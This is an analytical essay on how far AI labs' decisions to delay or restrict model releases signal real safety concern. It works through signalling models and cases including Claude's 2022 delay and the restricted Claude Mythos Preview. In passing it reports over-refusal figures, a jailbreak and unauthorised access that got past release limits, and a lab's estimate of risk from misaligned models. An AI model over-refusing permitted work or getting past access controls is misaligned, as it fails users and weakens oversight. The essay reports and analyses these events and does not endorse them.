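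Economists call such an action a costly signal. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) developed the idea using the case of employers who cannot see how productive an applicant will be. Suppose a degree adds $200,000 to a worker's lifetime pay, and getting one costs a quick learner $100,000 in fees and effort and a slow learner $300,000. Quick learners will get degrees and slow learners won't, so an employer can tell them apart even if the degree taught them nothing useful. If a degree cost everyone $50,000, both groups would get one and the employer would learn nothing from it.

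### The condition for an AI lab

Now suppose a lab has a system ready for release. Waiting costs it revenue R. If outsiders conclude from the delay that the lab is concerned about the danger, it gains a benefit B, such as trust from regulators or applications from talented researchers. A lab that really is concerned also avoids a harm that it values at h. The concerned lab therefore waits if

B + h ≥ R,

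and an unconcerned lab waits if

B ≥ R.

Restraint separates the two only when B is at least R − h and less than R. If R is 100 and h is 60, B must be at least 40 and less than 100.

| Revenue lost by waiting (R) | Benefit of seeming concerned (B) | Concerned lab (h = 60) | Unconcerned lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | Releases | Releases |
| 100 | 70 | Waits | Releases |
| 100 | 120 | Waits | Waits |
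| 20 | 70 | Waits | Waits |

In the last row, the lab is so short of computing power that it could serve few customers anyway. It would lose only 20 by waiting, so even an unconcerned lab would wait to get the praise.

The third row assumes that outsiders believe every lab that waits is concerned. If they are more sceptical, waiting again gives some evidence of concern. Suppose half of all labs are concerned, and a lab that waits gets 120 if outsiders are certain it is concerned, and proportionately less if they are unsure. If every lab waited, outsiders would think each one only 50% likely to be concerned, and waiting would earn 60, so unconcerned labs would prefer to release. In equilibrium, all the concerned labs and one in five unconcerned labs wait. A lab that waits is then 83% likely to be concerned, so waiting earns it 100, the same amount it gives up by not releasing.

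Scepticism does not help in the fourth row. Even if outsiders gave a waiting lab only half the credit, it would earn 35, still more than 20.

An outsider seldom knows which row applies. Suppose B is 70 and a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has a hidden chip shortage. A concerned rival would wait either way, but an unconcerned one would wait only if it had the shortage. Restraint is therefore 3.3 times as likely if the rival is concerned as if it is not, and observing it raises the probability of concern from 50% to 77%. The same limit of 1/s applied earlier to any rival with another reason for holding back.

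A release is also imperfect evidence that a lab is unconcerned. The value h covers only the harm the lab cares about and thinks it can prevent by waiting. A lab may expect a disaster but believe a competitor will cause it anyway. If that belief lowers h to 20, the lab releases at B = 70, just as an unconcerned lab would.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

Giving up sales is only one way a lab can make a signal credible. Political scientists have classified the options while studying how governments convince one another that they mean what they say. In 1997 James Fearon distinguished sunk costs, which a government bears immediately whatever happens next, from tied hands, where it bears a cost later and only if it breaks its word.

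Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these two types differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether its later conduct affects that cost. Quek calls the other two combinations installment costs and reducible costs. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies all four types to AI.

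| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Whether later conduct affects the cost | CSET's examples from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it can recover some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

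In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms made a message more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs also did so when it was low. If this carries over to AI companies, a small sacrifice will usually persuade nobody. But the experiments measured what people found credible, which can include dishonest signals.

### Claude's delay and the dispute at OpenAI

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compare two ways in which AI companies tried to show that they took safety seriously. In March 2023 OpenAI released its new model, GPT-4, with a "system card" describing its risks. Researchers interested in those risks received the card well. But Imbrie, Daniels and Toner judge it less successful as a broader signal, because OpenAI had alarmed its competitors by releasing ChatGPT four months earlier. Google, for instance, created a "green lane" to get products through its safety and ethics reviews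 faster.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional, and ChatGPT is a good example. OpenAI intended it as a fairly inconspicuous research preview, built on a model that customers were already using, but competitors learned more from OpenAI's products than from its writing about safety.

By contrast, Anthropic had its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 but held it back until another company had released a similarly capable product. The CSET report classes the revenue Anthropic risked losing as an installment cost and concludes that the delay made the company's commitment to safety more credible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the choice had lost the company the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*.

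This probably overestimates what Anthropic knowingly gave up. In the model, R is the loss a lab expects when it decides to wait, and in 2022 even OpenAI did not foresee how popular a chatbot would be. Anthropic may have thought it was giving up a modest product. It could also have ended the delay at any time. Quek distinguishes installment costs that a sender is bound to keep incurring from those it can stop, and finds the second kind less credible unless something else commits the sender to continuing.

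On the other hand, Anthropic could have expected little praise for the delay if few outsiders knew that Claude was ready. B would then have been close to zero, and Anthropic would have waited only if it thought the harm it avoided was at least as great as the revenue it lost, or if it had some other reason, such as an unfinished product. A sacrifice a company keeps quiet about is better evidence of concern than one it advertises, provided outsiders eventually find out.

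According to the CSET report, by delaying Claude, Anthropic was showing its willingness to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT then seemed to cause. Anthropic feared starting a race, which would explain why it felt free to release Claude once someone else had started one. A developer that wanted to know whether a chatbot like Claude would itself do harm could therefore learn very little from the delay.

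Toner sat on OpenAI's board when the report appeared in October 2023. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI’s Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman* summarises a New York Times account of what followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Toner that her report had put the company at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it over a data breach. He wrote in an email that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the report as academic work.

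Toner later alleged that Altman had lied to other board members to try to push her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

The board dismissed Altman that November, and he returned within days. By Toner's account, the board was already talking seriously about firing him, so it would be wrong to call the dismissal a fight about Claude's delay. Robison (2023) reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that she also said the decision was about a lack of trust, not AI safety.

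But Altman's reaction is useful evidence about the size of B. He believed that an unfavourable comparison in a policy report for specialists could damage his company while a regulator was examining it. If looking less careful than a competitor is that damaging, looking more careful must bring some benefit, even to a lab that isn't worried.

### Why honest restraint is expensive and ambiguous

Governments face a similar difficulty when they try to convince one another that they are peaceful. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that this is harder than convincing an opponent of their willingness to fight. A government that intends to fight can threaten to do so in public. Backing down would embarrass it, but it does not intend to back down, so it loses nothing by making the threat. A peaceful government usually has to give something up, such as weapons that it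 might need against a third country. Many peaceful governments are unwilling to take that risk, so they send only weak signals, which hostile governments can copy.

If a concerned lab delays a release by six months to show that it takes the danger seriously, it falls behind every competitor, including those that ignore the delay. It may publish a statement instead, but an unconcerned lab could do the same. A developer that sees only statements from its rivals therefore can't conclude that none of them is worried.

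Labs may also find it hard to bind themselves to a promise of restraint. Yoder cites experiments in which voters punished leaders less for breaking such a promise than for abandoning a threat, or not at all. A lab's investors might react similarly, since few would complain if it released a profitable product earlier than promised, though staff and regulators might object more.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They use "restraint" to mean how a country would use its power, not a decision to leave a system unbuilt or unreleased. They are especially doubtful that sunk costs would be convincing, because an aggressive country gains more from being trusted than a peaceful one does. It can exploit that trust later, so it will accept any sunk cost that the peaceful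 country would.

In the model, B can therefore be larger for the unconcerned lab. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth 70 to a concerned lab but 110 to an unconcerned one, which hopes to use it to avoid regulation of a riskier product next year. With R = 100 and h = 60, both labs wait. If h is only 20, the concerned lab releases and the unconcerned lab waits. Restraint would then be evidence that the lab is *not* concerned.

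Patell and Guest identify two further difficulties. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty large enough to restrain a country today may look trivial once AI has made the country far richer. The second, the type shift problem, is that the people in charge can be replaced or change their minds.

Both seem likely at a fast-growing company. A lab that gave up $50 million in sales when it was small may face a decision worth $5 billion a few years later, under different executives. Toner and another former OpenAI director, Tasha McCauley, wrote in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (reported by Hetzner). They drew on their experience at a company whose non-profit board could dismiss its chief executive.

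Yoder's last obstacle is that observers often cannot tell which issue motivates an action. China might want territory in the South China Sea for natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. The United States cares much more about some of these motives than others, so China has an incentive to claim a harmless one. A lab has a similar incentive when it explains a delay, because concern about misuse sounds better than concern about lawsuits, and both might be true.

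Neither work concludes that reassurance is impossible. Patell and Guest argue that it becomes more feasible when the audience is unsure about both the danger and the sender's intentions, because even a small increase in the audience's confidence may be enough. A developer is in an even better position, since it can combine a rival's imperfect signal with its own tests. But the rival may have a different audience in mind, and a lab that wants to reassure senators may have no interest in helping a competitor interpret its decisions.

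### Testing a particular delay

A developer can judge how much a rival's restraint reveals about its concern by asking what the rival gave up, who could verify the restraint, how long it lasted, and whether a rule written beforehand required it.

The relevant cost of holding back is the value of what the company could otherwise have done at the time. Withholding voice cloning, for example, cost OpenAI only part of what the model could earn, because the company kept selling the model's preset voices. A lab whose chips are already busy with paying customers loses less by delaying another product than one with idle chips. The developer should also compare the cost with the publicity the company received, since a short delay that brings weeks of favorable coverage may benefit the company overall.

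Outsiders can verify whether a company is selling a model far more easily than whether it is training one. Patell and Guest write that for one country to be sure another had no dangerous AI, it would have to confirm that the systems it knew about were harmless and that there were no others. Confirming that there were no others might require tracking large amounts of computing power to rule out secret data centres.

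Rivals had no obvious way to tell that OpenAI had ended its September 2026 pause until it said so three weeks later. If nobody can check a pause, an unconcerned lab can claim to have paused and keep working, and it loses nothing unless someone inside the company talks. Outside inspection would help, but according to the CSET report, transparency can conflict with privacy and security. A lab that let a competitor examine a dangerous model would give away some of what it was trying to protect.

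A longer delay costs more, so it can distinguish concerned labs from unconcerned ones when a short delay cannot. Suppose waiting costs a lab 10 a month, and the values of B and h are again 70 and 60. An unconcerned lab would accept up to seven months of delay in return for the full benefit, and a concerned one up to 13. If outsiders gave credit for a delay of three months, both labs would wait that long. If outsiders required nine months, only the concerned lab would. The nine-month delay works like the degree in Spence's example, which slow learners decide is not worth getting.

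By this standard, the 24 days between Altman's announcement of extra safety tests and the release of OpenAI's open-weight model are weak evidence of concern, since an unconcerned company could easily have waited that long. But the length of a delay also becomes misleading after a while, because AI products become outdated quickly. Once others were selling voice cloning, Microsoft probably gave up very little with each further month it withheld VALL-E 2.

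A rule written beforehand can show which danger a company has in mind. If its policy requires it to halt when a model passes a stated test of hacking ability, and the company then halts, outsiders know roughly what it found. It is harder for the company to choose a flattering explanation afterwards, and it could not have written the rule to hide this product's poor performance.

However, a halt under such a rule reveals less about what the executives believe. They may think the threshold is too low and obey it anyway, as in Bostrom and colleagues' advice to "comply in action, defy in thought". The rule is evidence of what the company thought when writing it, often before knowing what it would have to give up to comply. Restraint that no rule required depends more directly on the company's present judgment, but it could also have any of the other explanations, from weak test results to a wish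 for good publicity.

### What a promise to hold back is worth

A lab can benefit from promising restraint before it has held anything back. Suppose it earns the 70 as soon as it makes the promise, and incurs a penalty D if it later breaks the promise. The penalty might be bad press, departing staff or lost contracts. As before, R is 100 and h is 60.

Once the lab has made the promise, the praise no longer affects its decision. Keeping its word costs the unconcerned lab 100 and the concerned lab 40, after counting the harm avoided. The outcome depends on the penalty:

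| Penalty for breaking the promise (D) | Concerned lab | Unconcerned lab |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | Promises, then releases | Promises, then releases |
| Between 40 and 70 | Promises and holds back | Promises, then releases |
| Above 70 | Promises and holds back | Makes no promise |

Outsiders can learn something from the promise itself only in the last row. In the middle row, they have to wait until the lab is tempted to break it. Patell and Guest discuss raising the penalty by having the sender place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it breaks its commitment. They regard this as one of the more promising mechanisms but acknowledge that it has little precedent.

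Anthropic's safety policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed this pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic may have been as worried as before when it abandoned its pledge. In the model, if D is 50, a concerned lab keeps its promise at R = 100. If competition then raises R to 130, keeping the promise leaves the lab 70 worse off after counting the harm avoided. That is more than D, so the lab abandons the promise even though its concern, h, has not changed. Anthropic's decision does show that the expected penalty was too small to hold it to the pledge once circumstances had changed, which is the power shift problem on the scale of one company.

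Anthropic's decision to continue training should now reassure other developers less than before. Under the old pledge, continuing implied that Anthropic considered its safeguards adequate. Under the new policy, it might continue even if it considers them inadequate, because it has no significant lead. Its restraint may now be more informative, because the old pledge can no longer explain it, as when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026.

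At about the time it changed the policy, Anthropic made a different sacrifice by refusing to let the US military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department then cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and within hours OpenAI announced a deal of its own. This account comes from Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which cites Axios for part of it.

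The refusal does well on the tests of cost and verifiability because the customer itself imposed the penalty. It is good evidence that Anthropic objected to those two uses, but hardly any evidence of whether Anthropic thought it safe to train a more powerful model. On that question, the company had just given itself more freedom. Someone who asked only whether Anthropic was "serious about safety" would have found strong evidence for both answers in the same few weeks.

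OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, updated in April 2025, also makes restraint depend on competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

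Few people would believe a promise to hold back whatever competitors did, because the sacrifice it required could grow without limit. A promise with a stated exception, like this one, may be easier to keep and therefore to believe. The duty to announce any adjustment also helps outsiders, since a quiet change would leave them relying on a rule that no longer applied. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions are met, and the exception weakens its commitment just when commercial pressure is likely to be greatest.

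The clause also makes the number of refusals harder to interpret. Suppose two labs each hold back only as long as the other does. A third developer sees two refusals, but neither lab necessarily believes that its own release would do harm once its competitor has released. If the developer releases first, both may follow without having changed their minds about the danger. The developer would be mistaken to treat their releases as confirmation that it was right.

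### Looking cautious before a stock-market listing

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Axios, they had to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks.

In the same week, OpenAI and Anthropic emphasised different halves of this message. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop customers' tasks. Anthropic, whose customers had complained about refusals, said its updated models would step in 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity-related interruptions.

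A rival should be careful about reading this as a difference in concern. Blocking a nurse's question about drug doses does nothing to stop a terrorist, so a lab can remove such false alarms without accepting more danger. OpenAI's warning is slightly better evidence, because the company chose to accept some interruptions that customers dislike. But it was also launching a model it had rated as critical in cybersecurity, and regulators would have noticed weak safeguards.

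An upcoming stock market listing makes delay more expensive. Suppose investors value a lab at 20 times its yearly revenue. A delay that lowers expected revenue by $500 million a year would cut the lab's valuation by $10 billion. Taken alone, this should make restraint before a listing a stronger signal of concern, because an unconcerned lab would be less willing to accept that loss.

But a company whose product sounds too powerful to release may also impress investors. The critic Gary Marcus accuses AI companies of repeating a routine of "scare, hype, release" for seven years (Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*). If he is right, a frightening announcement followed by a short delay could raise a lab's valuation by more than the delay costs. B would then be above R, as in the example where both labs wait.

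Marcus's account fits a delay that a company announces loudly and ends soon, but it does not explain private restraint, such as Anthropic's freeze on changes to its main training environments in April 2026, which investors did not hear about until months later.

Anthropic has since listed its shares on Nasdaq, so investors can respond to its next delay by selling. They can also sue a listed company that misleads them, so its public statements about risk now carry a legal risk they didn't before, mostly for leaving dangers out. Its lawyers will therefore want its filings to list every danger they can think of, and a long list of catastrophic risks that a rival reads in a prospectus may reflect legal caution more than the lab's test results.

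## Claude Mythos Preview: one decision and several explanations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model to date, and said it would not sell it to the public. Outsiders know more about this decision than about almost any other refusal to release a model in the industry. Anthropic published more than 200 pages on the model, competitors and officials offered their own explanations within weeks, and a model of the same class with safeguards went on sale two months later. Even so, much of what happened is also consistent with several commercial motives.

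### From the leak to Fable 5

Anthropic had trained a model of this class by February and let its staff use an early version starting on February 24. A data leak revealed the model's existence in March, and Fortune was the first to report it, according to its article *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations so they could search their own code and open-source software for flaws. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* names eleven that joined a new initiative called Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered the companies testing the model up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

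The limits on access failed on the day of the announcement, when a few unauthorised users from a private online forum gained access to the model, according to Lowenkron and Anderson (2026), *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners, both built on the same model. When a Fable 5 customer makes certain requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, or seems to be trying to copy the model, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains.

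Amodei later said that Anthropic had held the model back for about four months. The public waited 105 days after Anthropic's staff first got the model, and 63 days after the announcement. But Anthropic would have spent some of that time on ordinary testing anyway. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Caution therefore probably added less than four months, though nobody outside Anthropic can say how much less.

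### Anthropic's own explanation

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, says the decision was "largely due to" the model's hacking abilities. Mythos Preview could find and exploit, without human help, zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic said defenders could use this ability to repair software, but attackers could use it too if everyone had the model.

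In one test the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In another it reproduced known vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks on the first attempt 83.1% of the time. Anthropic did not publish its full results, which made them hard for other researchers to check. Waters reports in a Financial Times column, *Anthropic's Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity*, that the security expert Bruce Schneier said the same warning could have come six months earlier or later.

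Outside organizations provided some confirmation of the danger. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities, about ten times as many as with Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network break-in from beginning to end. Anthropic was therefore not inventing the danger, but it could still have held the model back for another reason.

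Anthropic wrote in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". A rival might have assumed otherwise, because the rewritten version of that safety policy had taken effect on the day staff got access to Mythos Preview. Under the policy, Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low, with substantial uncertainty, even if it sold the model to everyone. It put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

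Anthropic held its first 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, in case the model damaged the company's own systems. The model passed and staff began using it, so a developer worried about loss of control should count Anthropic as having gone ahead. Someone who thought the scaling policy had blocked the release could easily have concluded that Anthropic feared bioweapons or a runaway model.

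The footnote also means that Anthropic chose to hold back although its policy would have let it go ahead. The decision depended on its executives' thinking in the spring of 2026, which could have been about hackers, chips or investors.

### Whether Anthropic had enough chips

Critics most often suggested that Anthropic could not have served the model to everyone who wanted it. The Economist, in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6, which suggests the new model needed far more computing power. Anthropic was already limiting how much customers could use Claude at busy times. Schneier went further and said Anthropic would not have had the capacity to meet demand for an unrestricted Mythos.

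In a memo to investors that week, OpenAI made the same suggestion, which provides a record of one lab interpreting a rival's restraint. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic*, reported that the memo cited Stratechery's Ben Thompson, who had suggested that limited computing power might have affected Anthropic's decision. According to the memo, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic ended the year with 1.4, and it expected the gap to widen.

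OpenAI had an obvious interest in this explanation. It planned to spend about $600 billion on data centres and chips by 2030, which some critics thought was too much. That spending looked wise if Anthropic was holding back its best model for lack of chips. But if Anthropic was holding it back because it was dangerous, investors might have asked whether OpenAI's next model would be dangerous too. The memo therefore shows what OpenAI wanted investors to believe, which may differ from what its own researchers thought.

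OpenAI's conduct suggests that it took the danger at least somewhat seriously. When Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a small set of companies. On 14 April it announced a version of GPT-5.4 with strong hacking abilities, for vetted users only. OpenAI said it had more computing power than Anthropic, so a shortage of chips is a less plausible reason for its restriction. But OpenAI was already selling the ordinary GPT-5.4 to the public, whereas Anthropic offered the public no version of Mythos until June. Concern about hackers can explain why both companies restricted their strongest cyber tools, but it explains less well why Anthropic sold no other version of the same model, unless its safeguards really were unfinished.

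Anthropic did not answer the suggestion about Mythos directly. When Bloomberg asked about the memo, Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement by its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, about a deal with Google and Broadcom. Rao had called it the company's "most significant compute commitment to date". The deal was due to provide about 3.5 gigawatts starting in 2027, too late to help Anthropic serve Mythos Preview that spring.

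A developer could easily give the capacity explanation too much weight because several people repeated it. Thompson, Schneier and David Sacks, a White House adviser who also speculated about capacity, seem to have reasoned from much the same public facts, and OpenAI cited Thompson. Some of the supporting evidence was even weaker. The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* describes speculation, based partly on Elon Musk's remarks about a model his own company was training, that Mythos had 10 trillion parameters.

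### The White House's objection

In late April, Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access, which would have brought the total to about 120. The White House objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Officials worried about security, and some also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many organisations without slowing the model down for the government.

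An administration official separately confirmed the objection to Bloomberg, so it is well supported. The worry about computing power is less well supported, because Lowenkron and Anderson attribute it to the Journal's unnamed sources. Those officials may have learned something about Anthropic's capacity during the negotiations, or they may have heard the same speculation as everyone else.

Anthropic's proposal suggests that the company thought it could serve at least 120 organisations, so a shortage of chips probably did not determine how many partners it had in April. It may still have lacked the capacity to serve the whole public. The proposal also shows that Anthropic considered somewhat wider access safe enough than the public could see. From the end of April, the number of Mythos Preview partners that a rival could count partly reflected the government's caution.

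### Copying, customers and publicity

The Economist describes two other ways in which a lab gains by restricting access to its best model. The first is that competitors without access can't distill the model, which means training a weaker model on its answers. Anthropic had a recent reason to worry about this, having complained in February that three Chinese labs were distilling its models on an "industrial scale".

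Restricting access also gives a lab more control over its customers. Many companies write software with tools such as Cursor, which lets them switch between different developers' AI models. If an outside toolmaker can't get the newest model, some of its customers may move to the lab's own product, such as Claude Code.

Exclusivity is also good publicity. Only one bank was on the initial list, and within days the board of an Asian lender had called in its chief executive to explain how the lender could get access. The US treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve summoned the biggest American banks to discuss the risks. Waters adds that the mystique helped Anthropic counter the fear that AI models are becoming interchangeable products with thin profits. The company was considering a share listing at the time, and filed confidentially for one just over a week before it released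 Fable 5.

Waters concludes that nobody outside the company can tell how much of the decision was self-interest and how much was caution. That is true of the exact proportions, but each explanation also implies a prediction about what Anthropic would do next, and some of those predictions failed.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Price | Partners | Internal use | Wider release |
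|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of hacking | Cheap or free for defenders | Organisations that maintain important software | Yes, after checks | Once safeguards work, with hacking blocked |
| Too few chips | High | Few, and preferably high-paying | Yes, perhaps rationed | Once chips arrive or the model gets cheaper to run, with nothing blocked |
| Fear of copying | No clear prediction | Companies that don't build rival models | Yes | Once copying is harder, with suspicious requests blocked |
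| Control over customers | High for outside toolmakers | Users of Anthropic's own tools | Yes | First through Anthropic's own products |
| Publicity | No clear prediction | Famous names | Yes, and advertised | While attention is high |
| What happened | Five times that of Opus 4.6, with up to $100 million in credits | More than 40 organisations, many of them well known, for cybersecurity only | From 24 February | 9 June, to customers and outside developers, with some requests sent to a weaker model |

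Anthropic's internal use of the model doesn't help us tell these explanations apart. All of them are consistent with staff using the model, and a company short of chips might want to reserve more of the model's capacity for its own research.

The high price is consistent with a shortage of computing power, but a very large model costs more to run whatever the reason for restricting it. The $100 million in credits is consistent with a wish to help defenders. The credits also make the price weaker evidence of a shortage, since some partners paid much less than the listed amount. A company desperate for chips would not normally give computing time away, although Anthropic may have thought the attention was worth it.

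The choice of partners counts most clearly against the explanation that Anthropic was trying to control its customers. Anthropic allowed partners to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, so a programmer who switched from Cursor to Claude Code that April would not have got the new model. Outside developers could buy access to Fable 5 through Anthropic's API from its release in June, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article. Anthropic may have gained some extra power over its customers, but it doesn't seem to have sought it.

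Concern about copying only partly explains Anthropic's choice of partners. Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business all got access, though all three companies develop their own AI models. But Google and Amazon supplied Anthropic with computing power, so it may have trusted them more than the Chinese labs it had complained about. In June, Anthropic blocked some attempts at distillation, which shows that copying did concern it. Even so, once it sold Fable 5 widely, a determined competitor could collect ordinary answers and train on them.

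Either fear of hacking or a wish for publicity could explain Anthropic's choice of partners. Apple, Google and Microsoft are famous, and they maintain software that billions of people use. The Linux Foundation is less famous, but it supports software that runs on most of the world's servers. Its inclusion suggests that Anthropic did not choose partners only for their fame.

The date of the wider release does little to show which explanation is right, because three of them predict roughly the same date. Anthropic might have finished its safeguards in June, found a cheaper way to run the model, or wanted a successful launch before selling shares. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for Opus 4.6, but Fable 5 went on sale at $10, according to Fortune. The new model may therefore have needed much less computing power, or Anthropic may have accepted a smaller profit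 on each request to win more customers.

The form of that release is more useful. Anthropic charged the same price for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model and probably need about the same computing power per answer. Yet it sold Fable to anybody and kept Mythos for vetted partners. A shortage of chips can't explain that difference. The rerouting also saved little computing power, since at least 95% of Fable sessions ran entirely on Fable's own responses.

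Anthropic had also described this arrangement beforehand. In April it said it hoped one day to let users deploy models of this class safely at scale, and that it would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model. It also said it would limit the hacking abilities of any public version. The June release followed that plan, although a jailbreak soon led to the suspension described earlier.

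### A shortage would not rule out fear

A company can be short of chips and worried about hackers at the same time, and either might be enough to stop a release. People debating the decision in public often argued as if only one explanation could be true, so that proof of a chip shortage would show that Anthropic was not really worried.

The earlier calculation for a rival with a possible chip shortage also applies here. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic was worried enough to hold the model back and, independently, a 60% chance that it had too few chips to release it. Seeing Anthropic hold the model back should then raise the developer's estimate that it was worried to only 63%.

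If the developer then finds proof of the shortage, the chance of worry falls back to 50%. The shortage would have stopped the release anyway, so the refusal is no longer evidence for or against worry. OpenAI's memo could therefore have been right about Anthropic's chips without giving investors any reason to think Anthropic was less afraid than they had believed before the refusal.

The details of the limited release can then raise the estimate again. Suppose a worried company would choose mainly defenders of important software as its partners 90% of the time. A company that was only short of chips might choose the same partners to match its public explanation, so suppose it would do so 45% of the time. Anthropic's choice of partners then raises the chance that it was worried from 50% to 67%. If a worried company is also three times as likely as one short of chips to keep the unguarded model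 from the public in June, the chance rises to 86%.

These percentages are invented, and the last step probably goes too far. A company that had used hacking as an excuse in April would have had reason to keep up the story in June, so the two observations are not fully independent. A company also gives up little by making the excuse during a shortage, as in the earlier signalling model. But it does give something up when it blocks hacking requests on a model already on sale. Anthropic admitted that Fable 5 would reject some harmless requests at first, and customers had complained about such refusals before.

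### A model of giving defenders a head start

In *The Oracle's Gambit* (July 2026), Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues asked whether a lab in Anthropic's position should give defenders a new AI model before everyone else. In their model, the lab chooses how many weeks of early access defenders get. A defender and an attacker then race over the same software flaws.

The attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and release a repair, which users take about nine more weeks to install. Attackers can also study a published repair to work out what it fixed, then attack people who haven't installed it. Each week, each side attempts one step, and a better AI model makes that step more likely to succeed.

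If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average, and the times for all the steps add up. Landolt and colleagues estimated these probabilities for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. For a single flaw, they imply the following average times, leaving out attacks based on published repairs:

| Who has Mythos Preview (the others have Opus 4.6) | Attacker ready to strike | Defender sends out a repair |
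|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Everybody | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When everyone gets the new model, attackers and defenders both work faster, but the attackers' lead grows from about a week and a half to three weeks because the model improves attack more than defence, especially exploit writing. If only defenders have it, they finish first on average. Withholding it from everyone gives up this advantage, so the study supports Anthropic's decision over both a full public release and complete secrecy.

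The lab's payoff in the game is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week of delay. Landolt and colleagues were unsure of the AI models' exact abilities, so they solved the game for 150 random sets of plausible values. For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, giving defenders a head start was best in 95% of the sets. The median head start was 12 weeks, with most results between 9 and 15. With two flaws instead of one, the best head start was 24 weeks, and attacks were about a fifth less frequent than under an immediate public release.

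Anthropic's partners had exclusive access for 9 weeks between the announcement and the public release, or slightly longer counting the small group that tested the model earlier. This is at the short end of the range for one flaw and far below the result for two. But the comparison is loose, because hacking requests were blocked in Fable 5, so attackers did not get the full model in June. The defenders' advantage may therefore have continued after the release. Landolt and colleagues leave such safeguards to future work.

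The 95% figure allows for uncertainty about the models' abilities but takes the weekly cost of delay as given. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on that cost, so they tried a range of values and chose one for which the choice of delay was not trivial. They estimated the abilities using five simulated security experts, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, based on test results and the models' system cards. The study also leaves out competition between labs, although a head start would be worth much less if another company released an equally strong model in the fifth week. Graham expected other companies to need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview, but OpenAI announced its own restricted cyber model within a week.

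### Why a good decision can have another motive

Even if the study is entirely right, it can't show why Anthropic held back. Landolt and colleagues assume that the lab cares about the defender's welfare because they want to find out what such a lab should do. A lab that cared only about its share price could have made the same choice, but the model doesn't include one for comparison.

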